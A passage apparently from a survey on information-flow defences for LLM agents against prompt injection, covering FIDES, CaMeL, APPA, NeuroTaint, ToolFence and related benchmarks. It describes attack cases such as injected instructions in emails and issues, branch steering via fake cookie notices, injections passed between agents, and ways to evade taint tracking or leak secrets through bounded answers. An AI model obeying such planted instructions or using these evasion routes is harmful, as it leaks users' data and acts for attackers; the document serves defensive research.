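These guarantees depend on correct labels, but the labels are often guesses. Microsoft's rule for private repositories would mark a customer's bug report as trusted if an employee copied it into one, and an injection in the report would then pass the integrity check. For email, Costa and colleagues infer the permitted readers from the sender and recipients, although the message may have been shared more widely. They also mention that a system could upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than the detector.

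Labels and policies can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang describe a tool that starts forwarding data to an outside service while its name and arguments stay the same. A policy written for the old version would still allow calls that now disclose data to the service.

Even with correct labels, FIDES doesn't normally check the answer that the agent gives its user. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an email contains an instruction to produce an empty summary, so the user doesn't learn what was in the inbox. An issue could similarly lead an agent to recommend a harmful package, which the developer then installs herself. The answer carries an untrusted label, so the harness could display a warning or apply a policy before showing it. But nearly every answer based on email or web pages would get the same warning, so users would probably learn to ignore it.

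Noninterference also covers only the channels that the attacker model includes. Sabelfeld and Myers list several that designers may have left out, such as how long a computation takes, whether it finishes and how much power it uses. FIDES does not cover timing or the length of network packets. Someone who files an issue and times the reply might learn whether the agent searched a large private repository first.

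Enforcement can leak information, as in the example of the merger search. Denning describes a program that commits violations in a pattern that encodes a secret, so that the program's owner can read the secret from the log of aborted operations. Raising a file's class can also reveal something, because users who may no longer read the file see it disappear.

### Label creep

A context label can only stay the same or rise. After *n* messages it is *ℓ*₁ ⊔ *ℓ*₂ ⊔ … ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ, and one more message gives

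*ctx* ⊔ *ℓ*ₙ₊₁ ⊒ *ctx*

Reading a trusted public document adds the lowest label, (T, everyone), which leaves the context's label unchanged. Further reading can't restore a reader who has been removed, because an intersection contains only those who are in every set. It also can't make the context trusted again, because the hostile text is still there. A trusted document that tells the model to ignore the issue would not remove the issue's influence.

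This steady tightening is called label creep. Sabelfeld and Myers concluded that it makes systems that track labels at run time too restrictive to be generally useful. If each message in Alex's inbox is between him and one other person, the set of readers shrinks to {Alex} as soon as the agent has read messages from two people. Under the confidentiality policy, the agent then needs approval to reply to anyone. Answering the first sender before opening the second sender's message would allow only that one reply, because the first message would remain in the context and block a reply to the second sender.

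Ordinary programs can avoid some of this. After an "if" statement, a program usually continues to the same next line whichever branch it took, so reaching that line reveals nothing about the condition. A compiler can lower the label at that point because it analyses every path through the program, while a run-time monitor observes only one. An agent's context has no comparable point at which an old document is known to have stopped affecting the model, so keeping the label high is the safe choice. The high label also covers later decisions that depend on what the agent has read.

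Costa and colleagues tested the policies on simulated banking tasks without attacks, using the older model GPT-4o. Enforcing the policies cut the basic planner's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5%. In many of these tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to make a payment. The file is untrusted, so the policy blocks the payment that the user asked for.

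## Tracing which inputs actually influenced an action

A context label blocks legitimate actions because the harness treats every document in the context as having influenced every call. This is safe but often inaccurate. When Alex's agent answers Priya's question about her own sales figures, it may use nothing from Marco's email, but the label still blocks the reply. If the harness could establish which documents the reply needed, it could ignore the labels of the rest.

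*Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption that every input influences the output. In open-source programs that call a language model, between 12% and 14% of the inputs inserted into prompts had no visible effect. The share is probably higher for agents, which carry old messages from step to step.

### Regenerating a response from fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, introduced the idea of propagating only the labels of influential inputs. Their method has four steps:

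1. The harness runs the model on the request *x* and all the documents *C*, and gets a response *y*.
2. For each label that is looser than the label of *C*, it keeps only the documents *C*′ at or below that label and measures how likely the model finds *y* when given *C*′ alone.
3. It chooses a label for which the response remains almost as likely.
4. It runs the model again on *x* and *C*′, discards *y*, and returns the new response with the looser label.

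"Almost as likely" means that

*U*(*y* | *x*, *C*) − *U*(*y* | *x*, *C*′) ≤ *λ*

where *λ* is a chosen tolerance and *U* is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text.

The method is sound because the model writes the new response in step 4 without seeing the excluded documents, so they can't have influenced its wording or put a secret into it. This holds even if an injection distorted the estimate in step 2, although a wrong estimate can make the response worse.

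The guarantee holds only if the document labels are correct and the second run contains nothing else with a stricter label. In an agent, that means leaving out any message the model wrote after reading an excluded document. The choice of label still depends on the full context, so whether a reply goes out could reveal something about a secret document, as in the merger search.

For the reply to Priya, the harness would drop Marco's message, regenerate the answer from Priya's, and send it. If the agent tried to send Marco the sales figures, the harness would either find no looser label or regenerate a reply without them. The method doesn't help a developer who wants to use her private code to answer a public question, because the answer depends on that code.

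Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two models from the now-old Llama 2 family. They wrote 40 short agent conversations in which a search returned one trusted and one untrusted result. In 20 of them, the trusted result was enough to answer the question. The method found the looser label in 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Asking each model which documents it had used found that label in only 9 and 16, respectively.

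News articles were harder. A looser label was possible for 647 of 3,465 questions, and the method found it for 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger. About a fifth of the labels it loosened left out a document that the answer needed.

The search can take a lot of computation. With only two labels, it takes one extra scoring run and one regeneration, but with reader sets, where almost every email may have its own label, the number of combinations can double with each document. If the recipient is already known, the harness can skip the search and keep only what that person may read.

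An attacker can't make the method loosen a label unsafely, but can stop it from loosening one. Siddiqui and colleagues note that distracting text in an untrusted document can change the original response so much that the trusted documents no longer reproduce it. The label then stays strict, and the user loses the benefit of the method.

### Removing labels without regenerating

A harness could avoid the second run by keeping the original response and removing the labels of documents that seem not to have influenced it, but safety would then depend on how accurately that influence is estimated.

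Sightline estimates influence from attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Xu and colleagues gave computer-checked proofs that a small change to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. But the amount of attention is not a reliable measure of influence, because a model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use, and text that receives very little attention can still determine the output. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use, and sets its threshold to miss no more than a chosen share of real flows.

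With that share set at 1%, Sightline missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of false ones, depending on the model. It took at most 0.2 seconds per call. In a test on an agent with information-flow control, it removed about half of the labels that came from unused inputs, and no attack got past an integrity policy.

A conservative label catches every flow from a labelled source to a call that the monitor checks. Sightline gives up that certainty for a known error rate, but the rate is an average over calls that resemble the calibration data. An attacker can search for a text that the estimator overlooks and use it repeatedly, and the 1% figure doesn't limit how often that works.

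Testing influence by removing an input has a similar weakness. If two documents contain the same instruction, removing either one alone doesn't change the action, so neither appears to have influenced it. On duplicated content, Xu and colleagues found that removal tests scored between 54.0 and 68.8, where guessing scores 50 and a perfect test scores 100, while Sightline scored at least 99.0. Duplication isn't a problem for Siddiqui and colleagues' method, because it only has to find documents that are sufficient for a new response.

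### NeuroTaint and influence across sessions

An agent's data also passes through tools, notes and later sessions. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen et al., 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which reconstructs the data's path from the agent's logs. It looks for cases where a *source* (a tool whose results an attacker may control) influenced a *sink* (a call that could do harm, such as sending an email).

NeuroTaint first looks for the source's content in the arguments of the call. It adds a unique marker to each source and checks whether the marker reappears. It also looks for strings that the source and the arguments share, then compares their meanings using embeddings. It repeats this comparison on small chunks of the source because a planted sentence may be a tiny part of a long page.

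Even without a match, the source may have influenced the choice of action. For example, an email that announces a false forwarding policy can make an agent forward other messages that contain none of the email's text. NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the action. The answer is a prediction, since NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent.

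NeuroTaint follows data through memory by storing the source's mark with the saved text and reloading the mark when the agent retrieves that text. In one scenario, an agent saves a confidential revenue forecast and copies it into a report three days later. The later session contains no trace of the original document, but the stored mark links the report to it. An attacker who could edit the memory store could remove these marks unless the harness signed them.

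Cai and colleagues built TaintBench to test this. It has 400 scenarios on 20 agent frameworks, half with a flow from source to sink and half without. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result. The only baseline was a version of FIDES that flags known tool paths from a source to a sink.

| Type of flow | Scenarios | Found by NeuroTaint | Found by FIDES baseline |
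|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Small part of a long document | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Repeated paraphrase | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Influence on the choice of action | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Trusted or unlabelled source | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Borderline paraphrase | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **All flows** | **200** | **187** | **108** |

Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated paraphrase, which gradually weakens the similarity to the source. An attacker can encourage this, as in one TaintBench scenario where the planted text contains an instruction to rewrite a confidential patient note instead of quoting it. NeuroTaint caught that case, but might have missed a longer chain of rewrites. An attacker might also avoid detection by planting the same instruction in two places, because NeuroTaint neutralises one source at a time.

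NeuroTaint raised 16 false alarms, compared with 106 for the baseline, but it wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output only shared a topic with the untrusted source. This is a serious weakness if the goal is to reduce over-blocking, because an agent that researches a subject on the web and in private files will usually write about that subject.

The comparison is also weak evidence about the full context label that Costa and colleagues designed. Within one session, such a label would flag every sink after an untrusted read, whether or not the text had been paraphrased, so it could miss a flow only if the source had the wrong label or the monitor didn't check the call. The baseline flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That suggests gaps in its tool coverage more than a limit of conservative labels. On two older benchmarks of unsafe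 agent behaviour, NeuroTaint and the baseline scored almost the same.

NeuroTaint examines a run after it has finished, so it can explain a leak but not prevent one. If it had been used to approve calls, it would have let through the 13 flows it missed.

### Checking where an argument came from

Users sometimes want untrusted content to influence an action. Someone who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file wants the agent to take the amount from that file. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes influence from support, since a tool's output can affect a decision without justifying it. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish informing a decision from having the authority to make it. A harness can apply this idea to individual arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, by checking whether each value came from a source the user authorised.

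*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives each task its own set of permissions. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a separate model writes these permissions from the user's request and a reviewed list of tools. Each sensitive argument must either equal a value in the request or appear in the output of a named tool. The agent may choose the other arguments freely. Ordinary code then checks every call and limits how often the agent can use each permission.

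Suppose the user asks the agent to pay $100 to BillPay and an injected message names Mallory as the recipient. A list of permitted tools would allow the payment to Mallory, because the agent is supposed to make a payment. ToolFence blocks it because the recipient isn't BillPay. If the agent needs a step that the original permissions omitted, a separate model reviews the request.

Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. The table gives their results for the model Qwen3-Max.

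| Benchmark and attack | Attack success without defence | Attack success with ToolFence | Utility without defence | Utility with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: text in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB: text in tool results or memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox: text in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

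When Li and colleagues removed the argument checks in a test with Llama 3.3 on ASB, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review of missing permissions barely affected security but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%.

AgentLAB was harder because its attacks spread false information across several records until a harmful step looked necessary to the task and the reviewing model could approve it. Li and colleagues also tested AttriGuard, which replays each proposed call with less influence from untrusted text and checks whether the agent still makes it. No AgentDojo attack succeeded against AttriGuard either, but 38.1% of AgentLAB attacks did.

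An origin check can't determine whether an authorised value is genuine. In a separate test, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. An attacker who can edit a bill that the user has asked the agent to pay can exploit the same weakness. Under Dongol's standard, such a payment isn't a failure.

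*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns acceptable origins for arguments from past runs instead of requiring written permissions for each task. It records which earlier tool call or user message supplied each argument, and a classifier compares the pattern with previous legitimate and malicious runs. If the result is unclear, the system checks a list of known values and, if necessary, asks a language model whether the call matches the user's request.

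Where an input came from can matter more than its value. In one set of tasks, some users ask the agent to email Lily White. In another case, the user only wants to delete a calendar event, but an attacker tries to make the agent email her. A list of approved recipients can't distinguish these cases, but Agent-Sentry can because in the attack her address comes from untrusted content and nothing in the user's request mentions an email.

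On the benchmark that Sequeira and colleagues built, Agent-Sentry allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. On the original tasks of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks when it had not been trained on those tasks. Many of them require the agent to take every important detail from a file, which looks much like an attack to the classifier. A version with fixed rules allowed 95.1% of legitimate runs and blocked 94.3% of attacks, but Sequeira and colleagues tested those rules on the same runs they had used to fit them.

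Agent-Sentry also relies on the agent's own model to report where each argument came from, and a model compromised by prompt injection could report a false origin. The system compares reported origins with the text of tool results, which catches some errors, but Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on the model's reports. They also expect it to miss a fake invoice that looks like a real one.

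Origin checks protect recipients and account numbers better than they protect secrets. An agent has to write the body of a message itself, so a rule can't require the body to match a value in the request. Agent-Sentry's list of known values leaves out message bodies for this reason. If the developer allowed her agent to consult private code while answering public issues, a check on the destination of each comment would pass even when the comment contained her salary. To stop that leak, the harness would still have to track what the agent had read before it wrote the comment.

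## Reading untrusted content without restricting the whole agent

A harness can more easily track what a comment depends on if it keeps documents out of the context where the agent chooses its actions. The planning model then works with names for the documents instead of their text, so an injection can't reach it and fetching a document doesn't raise the context label. Something still has to read the text, and designs differ in what reads it and how much of the result reaches the planning model.

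### One model to plan and another to read

Willison's Dual LLM pattern, proposed in 2023, splits an agent into two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the harness stores the summary under a name. The privileged model can then use that name to have the harness send the summary to a colleague, without seeing the summary itself.

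An injection in the email can take over the quarantined model and ruin the summary, but it can't open a private repository because the quarantined model has no tool for doing so. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the pattern as separating an agent's control flow (the choice and order of its actions) from the processing of untrusted data.

### CaMeL's program

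*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which implements this pattern with ordinary code. The privileged model sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a complete Python program before the agent reads anything. An interpreter then runs the program.

Suppose the developer with two repositories asks for a summary of the new public issues in her team's chat. The program would have three steps:

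1. Fetch the new issues and store them in a variable.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise that variable, and store the summary in another.
3. Post the summary to the team's chat.

An instruction in an issue to open the private repository has no effect, because the program has no such step and the issue can't add one. A program can contain "if" statements, and untrusted data can affect which branch it takes, but every branch was there before the agent read the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this control-flow integrity.

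The interpreter also records which earlier values each value came from and checks a policy before each tool call. This avoids much of the label creep in Alex's inbox. If the program computes a reply to Priya from her message alone, the reply's permitted readers are still {Alex, Priya}, even though the program has also fetched Marco's message. The harness can send the reply, which a context label would have blocked. CaMeL in effect applies the value-by-value tracking of Pistoia and colleagues to agents.

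This approach works only if the model can plan the steps in advance. It can't write a program for "do everything on my to-do list" without seeing the list.

### FIDES's hidden variables

The full version of FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, the harness stores that data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. It can do this field by field. For a bank transaction, the planner may see the amount and date but not the subject line, which a stranger could have written.

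The planner can pass a variable to a tool, query it through a quarantined model, or inspect it. CaMeL's fixed program doesn't allow inspection, which puts the content into the context and raises the context label, reducing the agent's later permissions. Each variable keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing an untrusted body.

Costa and colleagues work through a request to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting:

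1. The planner fetches the emails, and the harness hides their text in a variable.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and allows only "true" or "false" as the answer.
3. It inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is "true", it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another hidden variable.
5. It creates the event from that variable.

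The planner has now read one untrusted bit. Under a strict policy, this makes its context untrusted, so the last call fails. FIDES can add a data type to each label, so a policy can accept an untrusted Boolean where it would reject untrusted text. One bit can't contain an instruction, but an attacker can still make it true when it should be false and choose who gets invited to the meeting.

### What isolation cost on AgentDojo

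In 2025, Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. They left out the restriction on answer types because most of the tasks didn't need it. The table gives the share of tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads.

| Environment | Basic planner, no policy | Basic planner with policy | FIDES with policy | Steps depend on content |
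|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data in variables let the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed under the policy, except in travel. Many travel tools may run in an untrusted context if they reveal nothing confidential, so the policy didn't lower the basic planner's score, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. The stronger reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. With o1, FIDES's average task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than the basic planner's under the same policies.

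With a policy, no attacks succeeded against either the basic planner or FIDES. Without one, 152 succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could inspect hidden text and then act on it.

One task succeeded partly by luck. A user asked the agent to change the password if any transaction looked suspicious. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password without inspecting the subject lines, so the context was still trusted and the policy allowed the change. If the planner had inspected the subject lines first, the policy would have blocked the change.

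*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of completed tasks with FIDES and CaMeL at up to 30% in the 2025 tests. Later measurements of CaMeL confirm its security but show larger losses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in three of the four environments with five models, against an attacker that rewrites its injections after seeing which ones work. Its attacks on CaMeL succeeded 0% to 1.8% of the time. The same attacker raised its success against PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected text, from 0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o mini. But even without an attack, agents with CaMeL completed only 26% to 53% of tasks. CaMeL lowered completion from 70% to 40% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 89% to 39% with DeepSeek V4 Flash.

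Small models have trouble writing the program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had at most 12 billion parameters. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them on one model. Without an attack, the agents completed an average of 24.9% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for undefended agents. On eight models, more than 15% of runs ended without a program that could run, and on one of those models 68% did. Repeated repairs also raised token use to about 94,000 per run, compared with 28,000 without a defence.

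CapLite, the alternative that Xu, Liu and Nakayama propose, requires less of the model. Before the agent reads anything, CapLite lists the calls that will change something. Ordinary code then permits such a call only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other important details. No attack succeeded, and the agents completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, while using less than a fifth as many tokens as CaMeL. However, CapLite can't pay "the bill in this file" without asking the user, because the request doesn't name the payee.

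Isolation may reduce an agent's performance less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss under their extension of CaMeL tended to be smaller for more capable models, and was modest for the strongest ones they tested.

### Attacks that stay within the plan

Control-flow integrity doesn't guarantee that the data is correct. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a graphical desktop, where a plan has to cover whatever may appear on the screen. The desktop programs had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with an average of about 5 calls and 4 branches for CaMeL programs on AgentDojo. They kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on the OSWorld benchmark.

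An attacker may be able to influence which of those branches the program takes. A typical program checks for a cookie notice and clicks it away. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the quarantined model returned its position, so the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. In this attack, which they call branch steering, the program ran exactly as the planner had written it. A policy on tool calls does little to help, because "click at this position" has no fixed meaning that a policy could check.

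Isolation can also fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An entry in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the entry as data. But the coordinating agent then put the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The notification agent's planner read the injected instruction and wrote a program that sent the email.

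They had not enabled any data policies, so a rule on recipients might have stopped this leak. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attack success was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. So the handoff attack was rare in the benchmark, but any harness that pastes a tool result into a sub-agent's instructions is vulnerable to it.

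### Child branches in APPA

Dual LLM designs need a planner that can work with text it never sees. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, instead let an ordinary agent start a temporary copy of itself when it needs to read something untrusted. APPA stands for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra. The copy, called a child branch, works as follows:

1. Before the child reads anything untrusted, the parent fixes the form of the answer that it will accept.
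2. The harness gives the child a copy of the parent's conversation so far and the parent's current label.
3. The child reads the untrusted content, which raises only the child's label. The harness checks the child's tool calls against that label.
4. The child submits its answer, and ordinary code checks that it has the agreed form.
5. The harness passes the answer to the parent and discards the child's conversation.

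The child has to start with the parent's label because it starts with the parent's conversation. If it began with the lowest label, an agent could remove the restrictions on a secret by opening a branch.

A child branch gives agents an equivalent of Abadi and Fournet's Accept, since the parent keeps only the checked value. But the agent must open the branch before it reads the document, because a branch can't remove text that is already in the parent's context. Discarding the child doesn't undo its actions, such as sending an email. The harness also has to control what the model reads, which a gateway between the harness and the tools can't do.

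### How much a fixed answer can carry

In Kravchenko and colleagues' main example, a support agent reads a public issue tracker and updates internal databases. If the agent read the tracker directly, its context would become untrusted and the policy would block the updates. So the agent opens a child branch that may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component, with the last two chosen from fixed lists. The child reads the tracker and returns these values to the parent, whose label stays unchanged, so the parent can still update the databases.

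The number of possible answers limits what an attacker can transmit through this channel. If the fields allow *N*₁, *N*₂ and *N*₃ values, one answer carries at most

log₂(*N*₁ × *N*₂ × *N*₃) bits

APPA allows Booleans, whole numbers within stated limits, choices from a list and similar bounded types. It rejects free text and unbounded numbers. The example gives the ticket number only as an integer, so it needs a limit before the formula applies. Suppose there are 10,000 ticket numbers, 4 severities and 8 components:

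| Fields returned | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 2 | 1 bit |
| Severity and component | 32 | 5 bits |
| Ticket number, severity and component | 320,000 | 18.3 bits |

The full answer can carry little more information than two characters of ordinary text, which is too little for an instruction. Most of that capacity is in the ticket number. If the parent already knows which ticket it asked about, it can drop that field and reduce the channel to 5 bits.

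The limit applies to each answer separately. A child that has inherited a secret from its parent could encode part of it in a ticket number, and seven answers would be enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. So if the child has read private data, its answer stays private even after its form has been checked, unless the operator's policy explicitly releases it.

The check also does not ensure that an answer is true. Someone who writes an issue could get the child to report a serious security flaw as "low" severity, or to return the number of somebody else's ticket. Both answers have the correct form. Kravchenko and colleagues state that a malicious child can select any false value that the form allows, and that the operator must decide whether to treat such values as trusted. Unless the operator does so, the returned values remain untrusted, and accepting them raises the parent's label just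 as reading the page would have.

The harm a false value can do depends on how the parent uses it. A wrong severity may only delay a repair, but a wrong ticket number could send a refund to the attacker. Zhou and Zhang's one-word approval for releasing a draft is an extreme case, since a single false bit discloses the whole document.

### Endorsement, declassification and single approvals

Trusting the child's answer is an endorsement that the operator wrote in advance. Zhou and Zhang give another example, a workflow that lets an agent follow instructions from a manager's task list if those instructions only call for actions from a limited set. When no such endorsement applies, the harness can ask the user.

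Kolluri and colleagues compare asking the user to approve individual calls with asking the user to endorse the content the agent reads. Suppose an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a protected call. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the harness relabels it as trusted and the agent completes all ten items without asking again.

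Endorsing an email lets the user answer one question instead of ten, but the answer covers much more. Approving a single call covers a recipient and an amount that the user can see, whereas endorsing an email covers every sentence in it. If the user overlooks a planted instruction, it gains the same standing as their own request. Most of Anthropic's testers failed to refuse a clearly dangerous call, so it seems optimistic to expect users to find a dangerous line in a long message.

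Declassification is the corresponding exception for secrets. APPA handles it with trusted programs that produce a cleaned version of a value, which Kravchenko and colleagues call sanitizers. In one of their test tasks, an agent must look up a new employee's "onboarding buddy" in a confidential personnel file and email the name to another department. A redacting program removes the other personal details, and the policy allows a wider audience for its output than for the file. If the program fails to recognise a personal detail, that detail goes out with the name.

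Kolluri and colleagues decided not to offer declassification in their system. Whether it is right to share private information depends heavily on the situation, and they thought approving individual calls accounts for this better than relabelling data for every later use.

APPA can also approve one exact call. The harness fixes the complete call, including its arguments, and submits it to an authority, which may be a person, a set of rules or another model. The operator limits in advance what each authority may approve. An approval covers that call once and leaves the agent's label unchanged. For example, if the support agent later tries to issue refunds, it needs a manager's approval for each one.

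When APPA refuses a call, further reading can't make the call permissible, so APPA searches the operator's rules for a permitted way forward and reports what it finds. Suppose an agent needs to read a customer's ticket, which only employees may see, and then file a public bug report. Reading the ticket directly would block the report. APPA can offer a child branch or a redacted copy, or the agent can read the ticket and later seek approval for one exact report. A model under an attacker's control can request any of these, but it can't grant an approval or extend an authority's limits.

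### Planning around the policy

In FIDES, the planner isn't given the policy, so it discovers a rule only when a call fails. Prudentia, which Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and lets the planner see its own context label. Before the planner reveals a hidden variable, it is supposed to explain why it needs the content and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. If none of those calls is protected, it can read the content without asking for approval. Otherwise, it can request an endorsement.

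Prudentia doesn't change the enforcement, so a poor plan leads to extra questions or a failed task, and not to a forbidden call.

Kolluri and colleagues measured how often each design would need a person. In successful AgentDojo runs, they counted the calls the policy couldn't clear and any endorsements. The table gives results for OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025.

| Agent | Human decisions across completed tasks | Tasks completed without any |
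|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic planner with a context label | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Most of the reduction in this table comes from labels and hidden variables, which FIDES already had. Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger with o4-mini, where Prudentia needed 19.2 decisions instead of 36.8 but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

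Kolluri and colleagues also ran Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web-browsing agents. No attack succeeded, and the agent needed no human decisions. The tasks were easy to isolate because the user asked only for a comment or an upvote, and the agent never had to read what strangers had written. With each of the four models tested, Prudentia completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent, apparently because the hidden injections no longer distracted it.

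No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a user would approve every legitimate request and stop every attack, so the figures measure how many questions a user would face, not how well users would answer them. Fewer questions might make people more attentive, but the tests didn't examine this.

### How APPA performed

Kravchenko and colleagues evaluated APPA in 6,600 runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, using two benchmarks. AgentThreatBench is an existing set of 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked goals and data theft. Bench-Corp is their own set of 20 office workflows, in which an agent often has to do further work after reading something restricted. They ran each benchmark with ordinary instructions and with "chaos" instructions, which encouraged the model to follow embedded commands.

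The table compares APPA with two versions of FIDES from Microsoft's Agent Framework. One only tracks labels and checks calls, and the other also hides data and uses a quarantined model. Each cell gives the range of utility across the three models, then the range of attack success.

| Benchmark and instructions | APPA | FIDES, labels only | FIDES with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, ordinary | 64–76%; 0% | 56–73%; 0–1% | 27–66%; 0–3% |
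| AgentThreatBench, chaos | 69–77%; 0% | 61–74%; 25–31% | 24–74%; 5–25% |
| Bench-Corp, ordinary | 87–90%; 0% | 41–42%; 30–34% | 36–46%; 27–35% |
| Bench-Corp, chaos | 89–91%; 0% | 36–45%; 26–35% | 38–43%; 29–31% |

None of the attacks succeeded in APPA's 1,320 protected runs. When Kravchenko and colleagues relaxed APPA's policies on Bench-Corp, attacks succeeded in between 30% and 40% of runs, so weak attacks don't explain the result.

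The comparison with FIDES is much weaker evidence. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES policies themselves and didn't include several rules that Bench-Corp tests, such as the exact permitted recipients, the required order of steps or a limit of one release, so FIDES couldn't enforce them. They also designed Bench-Corp to exercise APPA's mechanisms, and they say their results concern these configurations, not every possible FIDES policy.

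On AgentThreatBench, which is more independent, APPA's task completion rate under ordinary instructions was 14 to 23 percentage points lower than that of the same models without protection. APPA did worst on poisoned memory, completing 71 of 150 runs, while the labels-only version of FIDES completed all 150. But that version didn't check the path from memory to the user, and under chaos instructions it let through 103 of 150 attacks on the same tasks. Some of APPA's failures came from the scoring, which required exact phrases that correct fixed-form answers didn't contain.

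The researchers also repeated Bench-Corp with parts of APPA removed, using GPT-5.6 Luna. Utility fell from 88.0% to 56.5% without child branches, and to 35.0% without the plans for recovering from a refusal. No attack succeeded in either case, so on these tasks the branches and recovery plans let the agent finish more work without weakening the protection. Every repetition used the same 20 workflows, so the evidence is narrower than the number of runs suggests.

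Kravchenko and colleagues set AgentDojo aside for two reasons. First, its standard attacks no longer worked on the current model they tried, GPT-5.6 Luna. With no defence, the model resisted all of them in 160 office-work runs and in 60 more with five types of attack, so the attack success rate would be 0% whether or not a defence did anything. Second, most AgentDojo tasks end soon after the agent reads the untrusted content, so keeping the parent's label low brings no benefit.

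The second reason is stronger. Ma and colleagues' results show that AgentDojo can still distinguish between defences if the models are weaker or the attacks adapt. But it can't measure whether an agent that has read a stranger's issue in the morning can still do protected work that afternoon, which is the main thing child branches are meant to allow.

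## Where the access history is kept and when it is checked

A child branch protects its parent's label, but it can't undo an email it has already sent. If company policy allows only one such email, the harness has to record that the child sent it, and a label can't store that information. The form of the access history therefore limits which rules a harness can enforce. A harness can also approve a leak if it checks the history a moment too early.

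### Four forms of record

Many rules that depend on past events follow one of three patterns. For example, an agent may *never* post in public *after* reading private code, may send contract terms *only after* the legal department clears them, or may announce a release *at most once*. The table compares four records that a harness could use to enforce such rules.

| Record | "Never after X" | "Only after Y" | "At most once" | What it leaves out |
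|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | If something interprets the text correctly | Same | Same | Anything the harness has cut or summarised |
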